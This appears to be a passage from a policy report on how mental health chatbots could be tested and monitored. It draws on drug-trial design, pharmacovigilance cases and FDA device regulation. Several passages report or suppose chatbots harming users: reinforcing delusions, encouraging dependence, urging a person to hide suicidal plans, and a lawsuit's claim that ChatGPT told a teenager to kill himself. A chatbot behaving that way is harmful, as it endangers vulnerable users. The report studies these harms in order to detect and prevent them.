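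Larger trials appeared in 2026, but they did not provide more evidence about people at high risk. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 American students to use a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. App users reported more positive mood and less loneliness than the waiting-list group, but no significant change in depression or anxiety. The researchers had not selected students for mental illness, and students typically used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. Two of the six authors work for the app's maker, and a third holds shares in it.

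In a 12-week trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, university students in psychological distress who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety than those who attended group therapy in person, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a pooled analysis, found no effect on anxiety across eight studies. It did find that depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower with a chatbot across ten studies. Those ten studies had 1,301 participants, including the control groups, fewer than the 1,500 people who should take a single new drug under ICH's guideline.

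The table below shows what the trials could have revealed about harm. The fourth column applies the rule of three to the chatbot users in each trial. The last column gives the adverse event rate among chatbot users that each trial would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing from an assumed rate of 5 in 100 in the comparison group.

| Product | People using it | Length | Highest rate compatible with no cases | Detectable rise from 5 in 100 |
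|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 106 | 8 weeks | 1 in 35 | To about 17 in 100 |
| Woebot, generative version | 81 | 2 weeks | 1 in 27 | To about 19 in 100 |
| Ash | 299 | 6 weeks, then follow-up to 12 months | 1 in 100 | No comparison group |
| Flourish | About 243 | 6 weeks | 1 in 80 | To about 12 in 100 |

A phase III drug trial with 1,500 people in each group could detect a rise in the rate of an adverse event from 5% to about 7.5%. The chatbot trials could therefore have detected a common harm that appeared within weeks, but would probably have missed one that affected one user in 200 or took six months to develop.

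Researchers can also miss a harm because they never measure it. Van Swearingen and Hull (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, note that earlier studies rarely looked for harms such as an inflated view of oneself. A depression questionnaire is poor at detecting this, and could even record the start of a manic episode as an improvement.

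### Applying the phases to AI

You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025) that hospitals introduce AI in four phases modelled on clinical trials. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe the proposal:

- **Safety:** The hospital tests the system on old records or in "silent mode", where the project team can see its predictions but clinicians and patients cannot.
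- **Efficacy:** The system processes live data, still largely out of clinicians' sight, while the team measures its accuracy and sets thresholds for monitoring it.
- **Effectiveness:** Several clinical settings use the system, and the team compares the results with ordinary care.
- **Monitoring:** The hospital watches for declining performance, bias and adverse events, and updates or withdraws the system.

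Silent testing works well for a system that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed, because the team can check a prediction whether or not anyone acted on it. A chatbot can be tested this way for only one reply. A developer can give a new version the first message of an old conversation and examine its answer. But the person's next message responded to the old version, and nobody knows what they would have written to the new one. To test later replies, the developer needs simulated users or real ones.

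Dose is also difficult to translate. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, suggest that the medical AI equivalent of finding the right dose is finding the best settings, such as how readily a system raises an alarm. A chatbot's dose depends on what its replies are like and how much the person uses it. Kirk and colleagues showed that researchers can control the replies by making a model more or less inclined to befriend people, but users usually control how much they use it. During the first six weeks of the Ash pilot, participants sent an average of 82 messages a week but a median of 51, so some people must have used it far more than others.

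A developer could run something like a phase I trial by limiting use to 20 minutes a day and raising the limit only if participants continue to sleep normally and see their friends. Without a limit, the people who find it hardest to stop will use the system most, which makes it hard to separate the effects of heavy use from its causes.

Updating an AI system creates a problem that drug trials mostly avoid, since an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient for decades. The Woebot trial ran in October and November 2023 and mainly used OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI withdrew that model from its own developer service in January 2024, and the trial's results did not appear until 2025. The results are still useful evidence that Woebot's safeguards could work, but they don't show how a newer model would behave with those safeguards.

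Makers of generic drugs do not have to repeat phase III if they show that their version produces nearly the same concentration in the blood as the original. Chatbots have no comparable measure, and test conversations are the nearest substitute. Hull and colleagues tested Ash, without its usual safeguards, using the audit that Weilnhammer and colleagues had used on nine general-purpose models. Ash scored 1.39 for concerning behaviour, against a median of 4.48 for the others. Slingshot AI could repeat the audit after every update and run a new trial if the score got worse.

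Nobody has established how closely the audit predicts harm, so two versions with equal scores could still affect people differently. Changing the underlying model or adding long-term memory would therefore justify a new trial even if the score stayed the same. Park and colleagues say that changes to an AI system may require developers to repeat several phases at once. They also recommend that developers not evaluate their own products, particularly in later phases. Each of the four trials in the table had authors with ties to the product.

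The choice of comparison determines what researchers can learn from a trial. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list shows whether having it is better than waiting for it, while comparing it with group therapy shows whether it might replace existing care. When a maker updates a chatbot, the natural comparison is with the previous version, but that comparison won't reveal that the chatbot encourages dependence if both versions do so equally.

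For many people, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is a general-purpose one. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of people with a self-reported mental disorder had turned to a chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. They found no significant differences between the groups. But with about 62 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least half a standard deviation, so it remains unknown whether a purpose-built chatbot is better for people than the general-purpose one they already have.

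### Whether vulnerable people should come last

Many people's first instinct is to give a new chatbot to vulnerable users only after everyone else has tried it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A developer knows least about a product's risks in the earliest stages.
2. Vulnerable people are more likely than others to be harmed.
3. Testing the product on less vulnerable people will reveal problems that the developer can fix before vulnerable people use it.
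4. Vulnerable people lose little by waiting.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second follows from the definition of a vulnerable user. The third is only partly true. Testing with healthy adults can find a broken link to a crisis line, but it can't show how the chatbot affects someone with mania, and the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. The fourth depends on what else is available, and is weakest for someone who has no therapist and no prospect of getting one.

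Excluding vulnerable people from trials protects them only if they wait to use the product. In practice, many of them will use it as soon as it is on sale. If researchers have excluded them from every trial, nobody will have tested it on people like them, and the risk moves from a few closely supervised volunteers to a much larger number of people with no supervision.

In the 1950s, doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses that seemed reasonable from experience with older patients. Newborns cannot break the drug down quickly, and some died as it accumulated. Testing more adults would not have revealed the problem. Yet for decades afterwards, drug companies tested few medicines on children, and doctors had to estimate doses from adult results. In 2003, Congress gave the FDA the power to require studies in children for many new drugs.

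The history of drug trials and pregnancy is similar. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness before its makers withdrew it in 1961. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. The disaster helped persuade regulators to protect women from research, and in 1977 the FDA recommended excluding most women who could become pregnant from early drug trials, advice it reversed in 1993. But thalidomide had harmed women and their babies in ordinary use, without adequate testing in pregnancy, and excluding women from trials made it more likely that other drugs would be used without such testing.

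The consequences were still visible in 2020, when the first large trials of Covid-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women. Pregnant health workers then had to decide whether to take a vaccine with almost no trial evidence about pregnancy, even though Covid-19 was more dangerous to them than to other women their age.

These examples do not justify admitting vulnerable people to every early trial. A supervised trial is safer than ordinary use only if the supervision works, and a person in crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent. If a developer has good reason to think that a chatbot worsens mania, it should fix the chatbot before asking anyone with bipolar disorder to try it. Chatbot developers can also begin with simulated patients, an option the makers of thalidomide did not have.

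The best design separates the order of testing from the order of release. Vulnerable people can take part in small, closely supervised trials early and still be among the last to get the product without supervision. Similarly, drug developers test many cancer treatments on cancer patients in phase I instead of healthy volunteers. For a chatbot that might affect people with bipolar disorder, the developer could start with simulated conversations. It could then recruit a few dozen adults with the diagnosis who are currently well, with clinicians reading the conversations and a named person ready to call. A larger randomised trial would follow, possibly with an independent board checking the results as they arrive. The developer would offer the chatbot to people with bipolar disorder generally only after that trial.

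Existing trials have mostly not begun this work. The Ash pilot excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, and Hull and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not extend to these groups. All participants in the Therabot, Woebot and Ash studies were adults.

### Enforcing the order in a public chatbot

A developer can follow that sequence in its trials, and also at launch if a clinician has to prescribe the product. A chatbot open to anyone has no such screening, so people with bipolar disorder or in crisis will be among the first to receive any new feature. Excluding them from one product may not protect them either, since they can use another company's chatbot.

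With age prediction, developers can enforce the order for one group, teenagers, though imperfectly. If OpenAI tried a feature only on ChatGPT accounts that its system classified as adult, the test would still include some minors, but far fewer than a random sample would. OpenAI could give the feature to teenagers at a later stage, with its own gate and evidence from trials that recruited teenagers with their parents' consent.

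The misclassified minors would have less protection than other teenagers because they would get the adult version. OpenAI would also count any harm to them as harm to adults. If the feature was dangerous only to minors, their cases would be a small part of the adult results and could easily go unnoticed. The company could reduce this problem by checking ages more strictly for the first test, for example by accepting only adults who had verified their age. That would exclude nearly all minors, though not vulnerable adults.

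## Post-marketing pharmacovigilance

Even large trials miss some harms, so drug regulators and manufacturers keep looking for them as long as a medicine is on sale. Their methods could in principle work for chatbots too, but most depend on records that nobody keeps for chatbots.

### From report to action

Pharmacovigilance usually starts when a doctor, patient or manufacturer reports an adverse event. Analysts search the reports for signals that a drug may be causing harm. Investigators then assess whether it is, usually with better data than the reports, and the regulator decides whether to act. It might add a warning, restrict who can take the drug or press for its withdrawal.

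The FDA began investigating GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, including semaglutide (Wegovy) and liraglutide (Saxenda), in July 2023 after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to FDA (2026), the existing trials showed no link, but they contained too few cases for the agency to be confident. It therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and studied the insurance claims of 2.2 million people with diabetes. Neither analysis found an increased risk. In January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning that three of the drugs had carried since their approval.

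This took two and a half years, by which time a chatbot company might well have withdrawn the version that prompted the reports.

### Voluntary reports and health records

The best-known reporting systems are FAERS for drugs and VAERS for vaccines, both in the United States, and the Yellow Card scheme in the United Kingdom. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, AEMS, to replace FAERS and display VAERS reports. The FDA says its older systems processed about 6 million reports a year.

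Reporting is voluntary for patients and mostly voluntary for doctors, though manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The great advantage of reporting is that people can report a harm nobody had thought to look for. But many people never report anything, so a regulator who receives 50 reports doesn't know whether they represent 60 cases or 5,000.

Active surveillance uses existing records. The FDA's Sentinel system analyses insurance claims and other health data, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink does similar work with records from several American healthcare organisations. These records include people who took a drug and came to no harm, so investigators can calculate rates. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 people per year for GLP-1 drugs, compared with 1.22 and 1.37 for two other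 types of diabetes drug. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk with GLP-1 drugs was 0.93 times that of the first alternative (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08). A large increase in self-harm is therefore unlikely in people with diabetes.

Investigators could do this because a pharmacy recorded who collected which drug. A hospital has no such record of who uses ChatGPT unless a clinician asks and writes down the answer. AI CERTs describes a 2026 study in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* that searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for such notes and found around 38 patients with possible harm from chatbots. That is about 7 in 10,000 patients, but not a rate of harm among users, because most of the patients may never have used a chatbot and many clinicians may never have asked.

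OpenAI knows how much each account uses ChatGPT, but not which users later go to hospital. Active surveillance would require someone to combine usage records with hospital records, which would mean identifying users and handling very sensitive information.

### The proportional reporting ratio

When analysts have only voluntary reports, they can check whether a particular event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is that share divided by the equivalent share for other drugs. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, give the figures needed to calculate one:

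| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | a = 94 | b = 30,433 | 30,527 |
| All other drugs | c = 77,172 | d = 36,064,379 | 36,141,551 |

PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 0.308% ÷ 0.214% = 1.44

Suicidal thoughts appeared in 94 reports about semaglutide. There would have been about 65 such reports if they had been as common as in reports about other drugs.

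Whether 1.44 counts as a signal depends on the threshold. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a statistical test suggesting that chance was unlikely to explain the result. Semaglutide does not meet this threshold because its PRR is below 2. It does meet a looser rule that EMA, the European drug regulator, has used, under which three reports are enough if the lower end of the PRR's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. For semaglutide, the lower end is about 1.18. Two analyses of the same World Health Organization (WHO) database, summarised together by the American College of Physicians (2024), reached different conclusions about whether these drugs had a signal.

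A looser rule finds more real harms but also produces more false alarms. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were reactions doctors already knew about, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and the other 17 per cent, about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is calculated without the number of users, so it can change when the risk does not. If another 30,527 people reported that semaglutide had made them sick, the PRR for suicidal thoughts would fall from 1.44 to 0.72, even though the same number of people had suicidal thoughts. Publicity can raise the PRR, because people who have just read that a drug may cause suicidal thoughts are more likely to report them.

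The reason people use a product can also create a false signal. *OpenVigil FDA*, a paper about a tool for analysing FDA reports, gives an example in which the antidepressant paroxetine appears to cause depression. Possible explanations include people entering the illness in the wrong field and the drug not working. Chatbots would have the same problem, since some people open one because they feel suicidal.

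The FDA's reassuring findings on GLP-1 drugs and suicide risk are weakest for vulnerable users. The signal for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide was stronger in reports that also mentioned antidepressants, and Schoretsanitis and colleagues point out that trials typically exclude suicidal patients. The insurance study compared people with diabetes and left out those taking the drugs only to lose weight.

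A chatbot company could use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to compare complaints about different versions of its product. It can also compare complaints per million users, because it knows how many people use each version. Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug.

### RotaShield and rofecoxib

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated children and 1 of 4,633 controls had intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides inside another. That difference could easily have been due to chance. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, a risk that a trial of that size could not have confirmed or ruled out.

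The trials did give regulators a reason to watch for intussusception. The vaccine's label mentioned it and asked doctors to report cases, and the FDA required the manufacturer to fund monitoring at Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare organisation in California. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine, compared with only four after other vaccines in the previous eight years.

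*Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compares the 15 reports with the number of cases expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. Without the vaccine, about 51 in every 100,000 infants would go to hospital with intussusception each year, so chance alone should produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. Only 11 of the reported cases occurred in that week, so at first sight there was no excess.

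But CDC knew that many cases would go unreported. Most of the infants had also become ill within a week of vaccination, usually after the first dose. At Kaiser, the risk in the week after vaccination appeared to be 5.7 times higher, though with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Early results from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. The evidence was inconclusive, but on 16 July 1999 CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations. Postponement did relatively little harm because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

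Larger studies confirmed the link. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a study of 463,277 children found that the risk of intussusception was 30 times higher three to seven days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. By the end of the year VAERS had 112 reports, most of which arrived after the suspension but involved infants vaccinated before it. The extra reports were useful, and most of the diagnoses were confirmed, but an analyst who looked only at the report dates might have thought the problem was getting worse.

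Rofecoxib took much longer. Merck began selling the painkiller as Vioxx in 1999. A trial the following year found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, in which case rofecoxib might be harmless.

*Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues* settled the matter with a trial that was meant to find out whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel.

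*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports that 46 of the 1,287 people taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. Because a placebo cannot protect the heart, Merck could no longer attribute the difference to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The company withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004.

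By then, evidence against rofecoxib had been available for years. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the trials and found that data available by the end of 2000 already linked the drug to 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. Any protection from naproxen was too small to explain this. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His superior at the FDA disputed the estimate (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

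The vaccine's harm was much easier to detect than rofecoxib's. A doctor who sees a rare bowel obstruction in an infant five days after a new vaccine will suspect the vaccine. If a 68-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack after a year on rofecoxib, the doctor probably won't suspect the drug, because heart attacks are common at that age. Rofecoxib roughly doubled a common risk, and there was no characteristic interval between taking the drug and becoming ill.

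The CDC acted on suggestive evidence, whereas Graham told the Senate that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95 per cent certainty that it was not. He also complained that the office that had approved a drug decided what to do about its harms. Graham was a party to this dispute, but the pooled analysis supports his view that the FDA could have acted sooner.

Most of the feared harms from chatbots, like the heart attacks linked to rofecoxib, are also common among people who don't use the product. Depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness can develop at any time, so a chatbot company that waits for a striking cluster of reports may wait for years.

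A harm may seem to start late only because enough cases take time to accumulate. In the first analysis of the placebo trial, rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk seemed to appear only after 18 months. With longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) found no substantial change in the relative risk over time and concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase.

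### Observed and expected deaths

CDC's calculation for RotaShield is an example of observed-versus-expected analysis, which compares the number of events among users with the number expected from the background rate.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users, and that without it their suicide rate would be 14 per 100,000 a year. The expected number of suicides is:

10,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 1,400 a year

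If the chatbot increased the risk by 10 per cent, there would be 1,540 suicides in a year instead of the expected 1,400. A count of this size typically varies by about 37, the square root of 1,400, so an excess of 140 would stand out. In one month, the company should expect about 117 suicides, and the excess of 12 would be about the size of random variation. Checking every month also makes a false alarm more likely, unless the company uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

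The background rate is a bigger problem. Men in the United States die by suicide at about four times the rate of women. If an equal mix of men and women has a rate of 14 per 100,000, the rate is 22.4 for men and 5.6 for women. A chatbot whose users were 60 per cent men would then have about 1,568 expected suicides instead of 1,400. The sex ratio alone accounts for that difference of 168, which is larger than the 140 deaths the company is trying to detect. Age, illness and the reasons people started using the chatbot could matter just as much.

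Investigators would also have to find out which of the people who died had used the chatbot. Death certificates do not record chatbot use, and an account with only an email address may be impossible to match to a person. If investigators could link only 80 per cent of the 1,540 deaths to accounts, they would count 1,232, and the chatbot would appear to have reduced suicides by 12 per cent.

The method is better at detecting large effects. A doubling of suicides would produce 2,800 deaths, which would be obvious even if the estimated background rate was wrong by 20 per cent. But the analysis measures only the net effect. If the chatbot contributed to 100 suicides and prevented 100 others, the total would be as expected, and the company would have no indication that it needed to fix anything.

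### Judging a single death

Investigators can also ask whether a product caused a particular event. A widely used WHO scheme grades the connection with terms such as "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". Assessors consider whether the timing fits and whether something else could explain the event. They also ask whether the problem went away when the person stopped using the product, and whether it came back when they started again.

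In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* also mentions a claim that ChatGPT had instructed him to kill himself. Assessing a death like this differs from assessing a drug reaction because there may be a complete record of what the product did.

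A chatbot transcript gives an assessor more detail than any blood test gives about a drug. It can show when someone first mentioned suicide, how the chatbot replied, and whether the chatbot suggested a crisis line or discouraged them from confiding in their family. With timestamps, the assessor can also see whether use increased as the person's condition got worse, and whether the replies changed after an update.

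A transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The conversations may omit an argument, a bereavement or a change of medication. The person may also have deleted conversations or used another chatbot. Passages quoted in a lawsuit need particular care, because each side chooses those that help its case.

After a death, nobody can test whether stopping use of the chatbot would have helped, and there is nearly always another possible explanation, such as an existing illness. Most chatbot-related suicides would therefore probably count as "possible" under the WHO causality criteria, however disturbing the transcript. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hide suicidal plans, the company should still correct that fault immediately, whether or not it caused the death.

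### Who must report what

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the report must include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services and its procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs, so it may cover some general-purpose chatbots.

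The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. It could rise because more users are in crisis, the company has more users, or its chatbot has become better at recognising a crisis. A company whose chatbot never recognised a crisis would report zero referrals. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but as the Daily Journal notes, the law doesn't specify which methods are suitable, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. The annual report also doesn't have to include deaths or hospital admissions.

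The European Union's AI Act is closer to drug regulation because it requires reports of individual serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems must generally report within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. But most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, and amendments published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them.

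The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company runs on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the office will also receive serious incident reports. A company such as OpenAI would therefore deal mainly with the AI Office, while a small firm that builds a therapy chatbot on someone else's model would usually still answer to national authorities.

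The Act's reporting requirement is narrower than the one for drugs. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a company has to form some view about the cause before it reports. American vaccine manufacturers, by contrast, must report any adverse event they hear about. This produces many irrelevant reports, but it doesn't let manufacturers decide which events look suspicious enough to report.

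Two newer state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers of advanced AI to report certain safety incidents. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks and ordinarily would not cover a single user's suicide.

Public databases rely mostly on the press. The OECD's monitor, for example, uses AI to classify incidents from news coverage, so a death that no journalist covers will not appear in it. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), calls a chatbot's role in reinforcing delusions "a direct contributing factor" to harm. News reports and lawsuits can justify an investigation, but not that conclusion. *Digital Adverse Events* similarly argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" implies more about cause than the evidence supports.

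### A dedicated reporting system

According to a review in *Psychiatric Times* (2025), there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Several groups have since proposed such monitoring. In April 2026 the American Medical Association asked Congress to require continuous safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for mental health chatbots, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for a reporting system for advanced AI in general, because many of its risks depend on context and may appear only after release.

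Such a system would have to concentrate on deaths, hospital admissions and other serious events, and collect routine signs of distress as totals, because it could otherwise receive too many reports to be useful. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal thinking. If each weekly case counted as a report, that would be over 60 million reports a year, ten times what the FDA's older systems handled for everything they covered.

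Companies also have reason to worry about lawsuits. The law firm Reed Smith warns that the FDA's new public dashboard gives plaintiffs' experts another source of material. If every report might become evidence in court, a company may investigate less or write its reports defensively. Aviation offers a partial solution in NASA's confidential system for reporting safety problems, which removes names from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from penalties. A reporting system for chatbots could offer similar protections to employees and clinicians without preventing bereaved families from suing.

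Privacy is harder to protect, since the most useful evidence is a conversation the user may never have shown to anyone. The initial report could omit the transcript and give only the chatbot's version number, the user's approximate age, the features in use, and the dates of first use and of the event. The company would preserve the conversation in case an authorised investigator needed it.

Voluntary reports cannot establish how often a chatbot causes harm, and the same is true for drugs. VAERS was still useful in 1999 because CDC could compare its reports with the number of doses and then examine hospital records. A reporting system for chatbots would need equivalent data from the beginning. Companies could provide monthly user counts by version and age group, so that 30 reports about a version with 200,000 users could be distinguished from 30 about a version with 200 million.

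## Device regulation for mental health software

Pharmacovigilance deals with products already in use. Device regulators can also demand evidence before a product goes on sale and restrict who can get it, which brings them closer to running a staged rollout. But whether these powers cover a chatbot depends mostly on the purpose its maker claims for it.

### Intended use

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. This purpose is the product's intended use. An app that offers breathing exercises to help people unwind is a wellness product, but it becomes a device if the company sells the same exercises as a treatment for panic disorder, even if its code stays the same.

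The FDA can infer a product's intended use from the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it, so a disclaimer alone does not determine whether the product is a device. An app called Depression Cure would probably be a device even if its terms of service disclaimed any medical use.

The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that gives people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day", or one that sends motivational messages to people recovering from addiction. An app for people who are ill can therefore reach the market without FDA review.

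### Three routes to market

Devices that do need the FDA's permission take one of three routes:

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Regulatory controls can give reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective |
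| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

In 2017 the FDA authorised reSET, an app that teaches behavioural therapy to people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, through the De Novo route. That decision created a new category of device. A year later reSET's maker obtained 510(k) clearance for an opioid addiction version by comparing it with reSET.

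The first therapy chatbot would probably need the De Novo route too, because a device that delivers a fixed set of lessons is a poor comparison for one that holds open-ended conversations. Competitors could then compare their own chatbots with the first, so the evidence the FDA accepts for it may set the standard for the rest. More than 96 per cent of AI-enabled devices go through 510(k), the route based on such comparisons, according to American Hospital Association comments reported by the trade magazine 24x7. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that 510(k) was inappropriate for AI mental health devices and that she wanted randomised trials instead.

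### What the FDA has authorised

By November 2026 the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health. In late September, Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device of any kind. The consultancy Innolitics disputes the spokesperson's statement, citing UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025, but UpDoc is not a mental health chatbot.

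By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 mental health software devices without AI. They include EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Somryst for insomnia, and Rejoyn, which people with depression use alongside antidepressants. In July 2026 the agency cleared Motivista for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, and like the earlier devices it does not hold conversations with users.

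The evidence for reSET came from a 12-week trial in which 399 patients received either their clinic's usual treatment or a treatment that included the program. In the program group, 40.3 per cent stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6 per cent in the usual-treatment group. But people in the program group could also win prizes for clean drug tests and for finishing lessons, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the lessons.

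### From prescription to self-diagnosis

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot whose uses expand in stages. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the first patient as having major depressive disorder and being tearful under growing stress. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try an app. This person's realistic alternative is no therapy, so the chatbot is easier to justify than it would be for someone with a good therapist.

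The committee wanted each patient to have a full examination before a doctor prescribed the device, including a check for physical illness or drug use that might explain the symptoms. It also wanted a plan in case the patient got worse. Members wanted trials that excluded few people and compared the device with something better than a waiting list. The published chatbot trials mostly used waiting lists and excluded many people. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that members wanted makers to measure how well patients functioned in daily life and how often the device missed a safety problem.

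Trials would have to be much larger to show that a chatbot rarely misses a crisis. By the rule of three, a maker would need to observe about 60 crises without a single miss to show that the chatbot misses fewer than 5 per cent. If 5 in every 100 patients had a crisis during the trial, the trial would need about 1,200 people using the chatbot.

Selling the device without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis removes the doctor's examination. Members would consider this only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They also wanted proof of the diagnosis, checks to stop other people using the device, and long-term safety data. Restricting sales to mild cases is hard because depression can get worse, and a buyer with mild symptoms may be severely ill three months later.

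The committee thought the risk was substantially greater if the device diagnosed people itself. Low mood can come from an underactive thyroid or from bipolar disorder, and treating bipolar disorder as ordinary depression can be dangerous. Members did not think the AI systems of the time could reliably rule out these causes, judge severity and detect suicidal intent. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way for the device to stop or bring in a human when it was uncertain.

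Members saw the most risk in a device that diagnoses and treats several conditions. They asked for several layers of assessment, years of further research, and biological or behavioural measures to support the diagnosis. They also worried that poorer patients would be left with a bot instead of the human care others received.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, warned the committee against rigid rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription, because many patients have more than one condition. His warning is a reason to resist part of this sequence. Users of a chatbot licensed only for depression will still tell it about panic attacks and drinking, and its maker has to decide how it should reply. A depression chatbot therefore still needs to be tested on how it handles other conditions, despite the committee's caution about diagnosing several.

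The FDA asked about users aged 21 and under in the context of the prescription product, so a version for teenagers would restart the sequence. Members wanted large trials run by specialists, designs for each age group, limits on screen time, and reports to the prescribing doctor. They were strongly uncomfortable with any future use by minors without a prescription or a clinician. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen went further at the same meeting, arguing that children should not use autonomous therapy tools until the tools had proved safe and effective in adults, though chloramphenicol showed that success in adults would not be enough.

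The committee's advice could become a set of gates if someone added the numbers. Neither summary gives a minimum number of patients, a length of follow-up, or an acceptable rate of missed crises, so two reviewers could follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

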